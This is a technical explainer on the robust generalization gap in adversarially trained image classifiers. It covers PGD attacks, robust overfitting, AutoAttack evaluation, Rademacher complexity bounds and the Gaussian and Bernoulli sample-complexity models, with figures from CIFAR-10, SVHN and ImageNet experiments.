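# The robust generalization gap: when low adversarial training error carries over to new data

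## What is the robust generalization gap?

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Engineers fit it to labelled training images, then estimate its error on new images using a held-out test set. Neural networks do well on these tests, but most fail on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that the network mislabels them. The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks every training image during training and updates the network on the attacked versions. The trained network can label nearly every attacked training image correctly and still mislabel about half of the attacked test images. The robust generalization gap is the error under attack on new data minus the error under attack on the training data.

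Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a typical case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They adversarially trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They used the training method from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), in which the attacker can shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network classified every attacked training image correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. It was right on about 87% of unaltered test images, so most of its errors on attacked test images appeared only under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave around 90% accuracy under attack with little difference between training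 and test images, so the gap depends on the data as well as the method.

### Robust loss and robust risk

Let $(x, y)$ be an input and its label, drawn from an unknown distribution $D$, and let $f$ be a classifier with a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ that is large when $f$ does badly. The perturbation set of $x$ holds every input that the attacker may substitute for it, usually

$$B(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

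The number $\epsilon$ limits how much an attacker can change an input, and the norm determines how that change is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most image experiments use, the attacker can change every coordinate at once, but each by at most $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs can be at most $\epsilon$.

The robust loss of $f$ on an example is the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

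$$\tilde\ell(f(x), y) = \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell(f(x'), y).$$

If $\ell$ is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the robust loss is 1 if any point in $B(x)$ gets the wrong label. Since $x$ is in $B(x)$, robust error is never lower than standard error, the error on unaltered inputs.

Averaging the robust loss over the distribution gives the robust population risk, and averaging it over the $n$ training examples gives the robust empirical risk:

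$$\tilde R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\tilde\ell(f(x), y), \qquad \tilde R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The robust generalization gap is $\tilde R(f) - \tilde R_n(f)$, in the notation of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Because the data distribution $D$ is unknown, experimenters estimate the gap as robust test error minus robust training error, in percentage points. In the opening example, the gap is about 50 points.

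### Adversarial training and PGD

Adversarial training tries to make the robust empirical risk small. For a network with weights $\theta$ that means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i).$$

The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. Solving the whole problem exactly over a class of classifiers is called robust empirical risk minimization, or robust ERM. No one knows how to solve either part exactly for deep networks at practical scale, so trainers alternate between them. They attack a batch of images using the current weights, compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked images, update the weights, and move to the next batch.

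The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the perturbation set and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big).$$

Each step moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_{B(x)}$ then moves the point back into the allowed set if it has left. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of $\epsilon = 8$. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

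### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier the inner maximization has an exact answer. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier return the sign of $w \cdot x$. The margin $y(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the label is right. If the attacker adds $\delta$ with every $|\delta_j| \le \epsilon$, the margin becomes $y(w \cdot x) + \sum_j y w_j \delta_j$. The attacker can treat each coordinate separately and does the most harm with $\delta_j = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, which costs the margin $\epsilon |w_j|$. The worst margin is therefore

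$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} y(w \cdot x') = y(w \cdot x) - \epsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Take $w = (1, -2)$, $x = (2, 0.5)$ and $y = +1$. The clean margin is $2 - 1 = 1$ and $\|w\|_1 = 3$. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the worst margin is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, so no allowed change flips the label. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the worst margin is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the attacker can flip the label by moving $x$ to $(1.5, 1)$. The attacker cannot flip the label when $\epsilon$ is below $1/3$.

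PGD finds the same point here. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, steps of 0.1 and a start at $x$, it goes to $(1.9, 0.6)$, then $(1.8, 0.7)$. The third step reaches $(1.7, 0.8)$, which the projection pulls back to $(1.75, 0.75)$. The margin there is $1.75 - 1.5 = 0.25$, the worst-case margin.

Adding a second point to this example produces a robust generalization gap. Suppose $(2, 0.5)$ is the only training example and a new example with the same label is at $(1.5, 0.5)$. The new example's clean margin is 0.5, so the classifier labels both points correctly and standard error is zero on each. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the new example's worst margin is $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, so robust error on it is 100%, while robust training error is zero.

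### Excess risk, the cost of attack, and robust test error

Excess risk, $\tilde R(f) - \min_{g \in F} \tilde R(g)$, compares a classifier with the best one in its class $F$. The robust generalization gap is the difference between a single classifier's robust error on new data and on its training data, so either quantity can be large while the other is near zero. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and some classifier in $F$ tells them apart perfectly under attack. A function that always answers "cat" is right on every cat, even under attack, and wrong on every dog. Its robust error is 50% on new data and about 50% on the training data, so its gap is roughly zero and its excess risk is 50 points. Now suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong at random, so that no classifier can get below 30% error on new data. A network that fits every training label under attack, including the wrong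 ones, and still reaches 30% on new data has a gap of 30 points and no excess risk.

The difference between standard and robust accuracy is also distinct from the robust generalization gap. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of attacked ones, so the attack lowered its test accuracy by 41.5 points. A network that did equally well on training and test data could show the same drop. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* by Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) uses "gap" for the difference in error on unaltered test data between adversarially trained and ordinary models, and its theorems about that difference do not carry over to the robust generalization gap.

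People most often confuse the gap with robust test error. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses "adversarial generalization error" for the robust population risk, while Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use "generalization error" for the difference between empirical and population risk. Anyone who deploys a classifier cares about robust test error, and a smaller gap does not imply a lower error. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network (ResNet-18) and a larger one (WRN-28-10) by the same method on CIFAR-10 plus generated images. The small network had a smaller gap, 2.03 points against 6.11, but classified fewer attacked test images correctly, 50.79% against 53.29%.

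### A gap of zero

Xiao and colleagues give an extreme example. They trained the same architecture, a 19-layer convolutional network called VGG-19, twice on CIFAR-10, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 (with colour values scaled from 0 to 1) and used 20 PGD steps in training and 40 in testing. The researchers measured each network's error on clean and attacked images, which gives four gaps between training and test error.

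| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The ordinary network has a robust generalization gap of exactly zero because the attack succeeds on every training and test image. The adversarially trained network has by far the largest gap in the table, but it resists the attack on about 41% of test images. Ranking the two networks by smallest gap would therefore favor the one that never resists the attack.

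Robust test error is robust training error plus the gap, so the gap is hard to interpret without the training error. When training error is close to zero, as it is for the adversarially trained VGG-19, the gap accounts for nearly all of the test error, and this is the case people usually worry about. The adversarially trained network also did worse on clean images, where its gap was about 16 points wider than the ordinary network's. Gaps should be compared at the same point in training, because robust test error can rise late in training while robust training error keeps falling. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) plots this pattern, known as robust overfitting, for CIFAR-10.

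### What a finite attack can measure

Every percentage in that table came from PGD, which does not compute the maximum in the definition of the robust loss. It searches for a point that fools the classifier and may miss one that exists. Any image on which an attack succeeds is also an error under the true robust loss, but the attack may miss other errors, so it gives a lower bound on robust error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and they call true adversarial risk minus measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack.

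The lower bound holds on both sides of the subtraction, and this has an awkward consequence. Write $o_{\text{test}}$ and $o_{\text{train}}$ for the share of test and training images on which the attack misses an existing bad point. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} - (o_{\text{test}} - o_{\text{train}}).$$

The measured gap can be smaller or larger than the true gap because attacks can miss adversarial examples. It is too small when the attack misses more of them on test images than on training images, and too large when the reverse is true.

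Attacks can miss many adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found that one CIFAR-10 network had a test accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. When they ran it on 49 published deterministic models, robust test accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure in 13 cases, and one MNIST defence dropped from 64.25% to zero.

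Part of the reason is that PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right label, and computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero. This leaves PGD with no gradient to follow, even if a misclassified point lies close by. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by dividing its output scores by a constant, which changed none of its decisions but restored the gradients and made the attack much more effective. The same mechanism could bias a gap upwards, because a network tends to be most confident on the images it was trained on. Croce and Hein attacked only test images, so their results don't measure $o_{\text{train}}$.

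For networks with plain adversarial training, probably not much of the gap is an artefact of weak attacks. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only 3 points under AutoAttack, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the large drops were mostly in other kinds of defence. For a gap of 50 points to be an artefact, PGD would have to miss bad points around half of the training images while finding them around test images, which seems unlikely. The choice of attack matters much more for gaps of 2 or 6 points, like those of Luo and colleagues, who rightly define the gap relative to a named attack (10-step PGD unless they say otherwise). It is also important to use the same attack on both sides. If the training figure comes from the weak attack inside the training loop and the test figure from a stronger one, part of the gap comes from the change of attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially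 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) raises the related worry that such mismatches undermine confidence in robustness at test time.

### Bounding the gap in advance

Learning theory tries to bound the gap without using test data. This is difficult because training selects a classifier for doing well on the sample. Suppose there are ten training images with non-overlapping perturbation sets and 1,024 classifiers, each of which assigns one of two labels to every perturbation set by a coin flip. Each classifier has a true robust error of 50%. Each also has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten training images right, so on average one of them does. If the learner picks that classifier, its robust training error is zero and its gap is 50 percentage points.

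Uniform convergence rules this out. It holds when, with high probability over the draw of the sample, $|\tilde R(f) - \tilde R_n(f)| \le \eta$ for every $f$ in the class at once, with $\eta$ small. Whichever classifier training then picks, its gap is at most $\eta$. It also ties the gap to excess risk for robust ERM. If $\hat f$ minimizes the robust empirical risk and $f^*$ is the best classifier in the class, then

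$$\tilde R(\hat f) \le \tilde R_n(\hat f) + \eta \le \tilde R_n(f^*) + \eta \le \tilde R(f^*) + 2\eta.$$

Whether uniform convergence holds depends on how rich the class is. One of the two standard measures of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, threshold rules on a line answer $+$ from some cut-off $t$ upwards and $-$ below it. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can't label the left one $+$ and the right one $-$, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in the plane can label three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways but never four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence for the ordinary zero-one loss. This guarantee does not automatically extend to the robust loss, which depends on labels over whole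 perturbation sets.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random noise on the sample at hand. Draw a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, for each of the $n$ examples, and let the class do its best to agree with the signs:

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(H) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big[\sup_{h \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(z_i)\Big].$$

With two examples, a class with a single function has complexity 0, since the random signs cancel on average. A class that holds only the constants $+1$ and $-1$ matches the signs perfectly when the two signs are equal, which is half the time, and scores 0 otherwise, so its complexity is 1/2. A class that realizes all four sign patterns always matches and has complexity 1. For losses, which are 0 or 1 instead of $-1$ or $+1$, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 1/2.

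For the gap, the class to measure is $\tilde H$, the robust losses of all classifiers in $F$, and theorists call its complexity the adversarial Rademacher complexity. If the loss lies between 0 and $C$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $f$ in $F$,

$$\tilde R(f) \le \tilde R_n(f) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde H) + 3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Robust risk is at most the robust training risk, plus twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a confidence term. Yin and colleagues derived this bound by using the robust loss in the classical result. They add that, up to constants, Rademacher complexity also bounds the largest generalization gap in the class from below, so it is the right quantity for uniform convergence.

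For CIFAR-10, with $n = 50{,}000$, $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence term is about 0.018, so nearly all of the adversarially trained VGG-19's gap of 58.9 percentage points has to come from the complexity term. Taking the measured errors at face value, any class fixed in advance that contains this network must have an adversarial Rademacher complexity of at least $(0.589 - 0.018)/2 \approx 0.285$, more than half of the maximum, except on the 5% of samples where the bound can fail. A better proof cannot lower this figure, because it follows from the network's actual gap. Restricting the class, for example by limiting the size of the weights, can guarantee a smaller gap only by excluding networks like this one, and the remaining networks may no longer fit the attacked training images. When Xiao and colleagues raised weight decay, a penalty on large weights, generalization improved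 but the fit to the training data got worse.

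## How large is the gap, and when does it open during training?

The first measurements found a small gap on MNIST and one of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues plotted robust training and test error throughout training, and the two curves stayed close together on MNIST but separated on CIFAR-10. No published result at the time beat their 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so careless training does not explain the gap. The CIFAR-10 gap also looked odd because well-tuned convolutional networks seldom overfit much on standard image data in ordinary training.

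Those figures describe networks at the end of training, and the end turned out to be a bad moment to measure them.

### The rise after the learning rate cut

Deep learning practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because test error on clean images tends to keep falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this practice is harmful in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a 28-layer wide residual network, training for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. The attacker had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and took ten PGD steps of size 2/255.

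Nothing looked unusual for the first 100 epochs. Just after the first learning rate cut, robust test error dropped sharply to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. The paper calls this robust overfitting. Someone who checked only clean test images would have missed it, because standard test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

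They found the same pattern on three other data sets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Norm and radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Standard error at best | Standard error at end |
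|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
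| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ (radius unclear) | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

I would read the two ImageNet rows as evidence that overfitting happens on ImageNet, but not as good estimates of its usual size. Rice and colleagues continued training published robust models instead of training from scratch, with a final learning rate of 0.001. The $\ell_\infty$ model started at 66.4% robust test error, improved to 62.7%, and then got much worse. Its error over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of almost 9 points, and its error on clean images rose by 13.5 points, which did not happen on SVHN or CIFAR-10. The paper also gives three different values for the $\ell_2$ radius (76/255, 128/255 and 3), and the attack's step size of 0.5 suggests that 3 is the correct one.

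ImageNet aside, the rise under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is 6.6 to 8.2 points.

Robust test error can rise without a learning rate cut. On SVHN, it began to climb before any cut, and after only nine epochs under the $\ell_2$ attack. Rice and colleagues had started those runs at a learning rate of 0.01, which they suspect was already low enough for overfitting to begin. On CIFAR-10, they also replaced the sudden cut with gentler schedules, including a linear decrease, a cosine curve and a staircase spread over 500 epochs. The curves became smoother, but the error still rose late in training, and its lowest point was always higher than with the sudden cut.

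Training against the weaker one-step attack, FGSM, gave the same result, with robust test error rising from 53.7% to 59.8%. FGSM training can also fail in a different way, called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. Testing the network on the training images with a stronger attack reveals this failure. That test doesn't reveal robust overfitting, because the network keeps improving on the training images while getting worse on test images under the same attack.

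### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

Early stopping means keeping the saved copy of the network, or checkpoint, that had the lowest error on held-out data. This makes little difference in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training it improved results about as much as the algorithmic progress of the preceding years.

The clearest case is TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its inventors reported 43.4% robust test error on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally saw as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues reran the public TRADES code with the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues. The best checkpoint had 44.1% robust test error, but the error rose to 50.6% by the end of training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, the best checkpoint from plain PGD training had 42.3% error,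 slightly better than the published TRADES result.

Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from when its training stopped. The public code ends at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning rate cut, which is very close to the best stopping point. Under Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger attack, the early-stopped figures were 45.0% for TRADES and 43.2% for plain PGD training, so the ranking does not depend on the attack.

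These checkpoints were chosen because they did best on the test set, which leaks information about it. Rice and colleagues checked how much this matters with a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18. They held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and stopped training according to the error on those. The resulting network had 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set, so choosing on the test set understates the error by only about 0.2 points.

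### Regularization, data augmentation and width

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the same ResNet-18, and none of them alone beat early stopping. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, had a final robust test error of 48.8%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, had 49.1%, and $\ell_1$ regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, had 53.0%. For weight decay they report two final errors, 55.2% and 51.4%, but only 55.2% matches the best error of 46.4% and the 8.8-point rise they list with it.

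Combining a remedy with early stopping hardly helped either. The best checkpoints had errors between 46.3% and 48.6%, at most 0.4 points better than early stopping alone. Only extra unlabelled images made a significant difference, lowering the best checkpoint's error to 40.2%.

Very strong penalties on the weights closed the gap completely, but the networks then fitted the attacked training images so badly that their robust test error was higher than before.

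In ordinary training, test error often falls as networks grow, then rises, then falls again. This pattern, known as double descent, has been used to explain why very large networks do not overfit. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of many widths and found double descent in robust test error too. Longer training also lets a network fit more, but it eventually raised this error at every width. With their usual width factor of 10, robust test error rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end of training. With a width factor of 20, the largest their hardware could run, it still rose from 41.8% to 48.8%.

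### How much of the gap is there at the best checkpoint?

Early stopping removes only part of the gap. Write $G$ for the gap, $E_{\text{test}}$ and $E_{\text{train}}$ for robust test and training error, $b$ for the epoch with the lowest robust test error and $T$ for the last epoch. Then

$$G_T = G_b + \big[E_{\text{test}}(T) - E_{\text{test}}(b)\big] + \big[E_{\text{train}}(b) - E_{\text{train}}(T)\big].$$

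The first bracket is the late rise in test error, which is 8.2 points for the wide network on CIFAR-10. The second is the further fall in training error, which widens the gap without making the network worse on new data. Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint had a higher robust training error than the final network at every width, so both brackets are positive.

In adversarial distillation, a network (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of an already trained robust network (the teacher). In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) ran five versions of the method with a teacher that was confident even about training images that students find hard. On average, the students ended with 57.5% robust test error under 20-step PGD and a gap of 53.2 points, so their robust training error was about 4.3%. Their robust test error had been 7.2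 points lower at its lowest during training.

Training error at that best point can be estimated from another experiment, in which Lee and Chung trained ten ResNet-18 students for each of several teachers and examined each student at its peak. With a teacher from the same source as the confident one, all ten students misclassified the same 8,047 of the 50,000 training images, so each had a training error of at least 16%. If the students in the two experiments were alike, training error fell by at least 12 points after the peak. Of the final 53-point gap, about 7 points came from rising test error, at least 12 came from falling training error, and at most 34 already existed at the best checkpoint. The gap at the best checkpoint could be well below 34 points, because each student also made errors that were not common to all ten.

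Preventing the late rise in test error does not remove the gap. When Lee and Chung used a teacher that was less certain about the hard images, test error rose only 0.5 points from its lowest value. The students finished with a much better robust test error of 45.0%, but their robust training error was about 16.9%, so the gap was still 28.1 points.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The late rise in robust test error still appears in current experiments with plain adversarial training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached its lowest robust test error at epoch 108 of 200. At a radius of 8/255, the error then rose from 52.2% to 57.5% by the end of training. The rise was smaller at larger radii (4.6 points at 12/255 and 3.2 points at 16/255) and also mild at 2/255, so the effect seems strongest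 around 8/255, the radius most researchers use.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports the same spike in accuracy after the learning rate is cut at epoch 100, followed by the same decline. It also describes BETA-AT, a variant that gives the attacker and the trainer separate objectives and does not show the late decline. BETA-AT's best checkpoint was only about as good as those of the other methods, so its main advantage was that it did not need early stopping.

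The size of the gap now depends heavily on the training method. Plain adversarial training run to the end still produces gaps like those of 2018, such as the 58.9 points of the VGG-19 network described earlier. Xiao and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 gap for improved methods from 2020 and 2021 at about 20 points, with roughly 80% robust accuracy on training images and 60% on test images.

Luo and colleagues report even smaller gaps. They compared eight methods using a WRN-28-10 network and measured each with 10-step PGD on both training and test images. The table shows the methods with the largest and smallest gaps on each data set. HICAT is their own method. The training errors were calculated from the test errors and gaps they report.

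| Data and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Method | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CFA | 31.77 | 42.13 | 10.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | HICAT | 35.27 | 38.13 | 2.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SGLR | 50.90 | 66.57 | 15.67 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | HICAT | 59.59 | 62.71 | 3.12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | SGLR | 35.76 | 55.48 | 19.72 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | HICAT | 43.37 | 52.09 | 8.72 |

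None of these networks comes close to fitting its attacked training images, which is much of the reason their gaps are smaller than the 50-point ones. On CIFAR-10, HICAT's gap is 7.5 points smaller than CFA's. HICAT's lower test error accounts for 4 of those points, and its worse fit to the training data accounts for the other 3.5. The schedule probably matters as well. Luo and colleagues trained on CIFAR for 100 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 80, which left 20 epochs for overfitting to develop, compared with 100 for Rice and colleagues. Rice and colleagues had already noticed that such a short schedule is in effect early stopping. When they trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES for 100 epochs, they saw no late rise in test error.

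The gap also appears in a vision transformer. When Luo and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with the same eight methods, the gaps ran from 9.79 to 17.56 points, about the same range as for the convolutional network.

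## Does robust learning need more data than standard learning?

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the 50-point gap they had measured may arise because CIFAR-10 has enough images to train an accurate network but too few to train a robust one. To support this, they proved that for a very simple data distribution, a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the dimension of the data, whatever the learning algorithm.

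### The Gaussian model

The data come in two equally common classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An example is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed vector in $d$ dimensions that the learner does not know, and $g$ is independent standard normal noise in every coordinate. One class is centred at $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size about 1. The noise level $\sigma$ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate swamps the signal. The classes are still easy to tell apart because a classifier can combine many coordinates.

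The simplest learning rule averages the training examples, after flipping the sign of those with label $-1$, and classifies by the sign of $w \cdot x$:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with high probability this rule has a standard error of at most 1% after one example. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\epsilon$, it has a robust error of at most 1% after about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, for $\epsilon$ up to 1/4. For very small $\epsilon$, below $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough. They also proved that no rule can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1 - 1/d)$, averaged over a random choice of $\theta$, which is almost no better than always giving the same answer.

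### Why the errors cancel without an attacker and add up with one

The averaged vector $w$ equals $\theta$ plus an error, and the error in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose every coordinate of $\theta$ is $\pm 1$. On a new example, the true signal contributes about 1 per coordinate to the margin $y(w \cdot x)$, or $d$ in total. The contributions from the errors in $w$ have random signs, so they mostly cancel.

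An $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers the margin by $\epsilon|w_j|$ in every coordinate, and these losses add up. When the estimation error in $w_j$ is much larger than the signal, $|w_j|$ averages about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the attack reduces a margin of $d$ by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d/\sqrt{n}$. This reduction exceeds the margin if $n$ is below about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, this threshold is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, as in the theorem.

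We can set $d = 3072$, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, with $\sigma = 5$ (about two thirds of $d^{1/4}$) and $\epsilon = 0.25$. With one training example, the classifier typically has a standard error of about 1.5% and a robust error of about 50%. Robust error falls to about 21% with two examples and about 1% with five.

The same classifier has a robust generalization gap of about 50 points. Its margin on its training example is about $26d$, because the noise in $w$ matches the noise in that example. The attack removes only about $d$ of this margin, so the robust training error is zero.

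### Why no other algorithm can do better

The lower bound has to cover every possible learning rule, so the proof uses what can be inferred about $\theta$ from the training examples. Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. The best guess for $\theta$ given the $n$ examples is then a vector $m$, which is the average shrunk toward zero. Its coordinates have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. Given only those examples, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred at $m$, and a new negative example follows the same Gaussian centred at $-m$.

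If every coordinate of $m$ is at most $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and any classifier is wrong half the time. The $\log d$ arises because the attack must cancel every coordinate, and the largest of $d$ normal values is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$.

Someone who knew $\theta$ could easily resist this attack, because the coordinates of $\theta$ are around 1 and $\epsilon$ is much smaller. The attacker needs only the training examples, since the same shift works on every classifier learned from them. Schmidt and colleagues point out that this resembles how adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another.

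The main theorems leave the constants unspecified. At $d = 3072$, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 and $\log d$ about 8, so the number of examples needed is between $7\epsilon^2$ and $55\epsilon^2$, each times an unknown constant. The appendix gives explicit constants, but they are too loose to help. For $\epsilon = 1/4$, the upper bound is 222 examples, and the lower bound is 0.05 of an example even at $\sigma = d^{1/4}$. The lower bound exceeds one example only when $d$ reaches about 4 million. The theorems describe how the requirement grows with dimension, but they can't show that 50,000 images are too few for CIFAR-10.

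Schmidt and colleagues also discuss ways around the need for more data. Real images may be less noisy than the data in the model, or an algorithm may work for the kind of $\theta$ that occurs in practice even if it fails for most others. The architecture of a convolutional network already includes some knowledge of which $\theta$ occur in practice.

### The Bernoulli model and thresholding

Schmidt and colleagues built another model to explain why MNIST has a small gap. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so in this model every coordinate of $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The two classes have opposite sign patterns, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability $\frac12 + \tau$. With $\tau$ of order $d^{-1/4}$, one training example is again enough for a standard error of 1%.

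A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, at least of order $\epsilon^2 d/\log d$. It can resist only small attacks here, because once $\epsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on. At the largest useful $\epsilon$, which is of order $d^{-1/4}$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d}$ up to the logarithm, about the same as in the Gaussian model.

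A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids the problem by first replacing every coordinate with $+1$ if it is at least 0 and with $-1$ otherwise. If an attacker moves a coordinate from $-1$ to $-0.3$, the threshold restores it to $-1$. One training example is then enough for 1% robust error at any $\epsilon$ below 1. No similar fix exists for the Gaussian model, because its lower bound also covers nonlinear classifiers. So two distributions that are equally easy for standard learning can differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ in the number of examples robust learning needs.

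### Training on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Schmidt and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on class-balanced subsets of three image data sets, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. They attacked the test images with 20-step PGD, and for each subset size they kept the best result across training radii and network sizes. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy on attacked test images than on clean ones. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off long before robust accuracy did. The CIFAR-10 results were harder to interpret because even the best robust accuracy was low.

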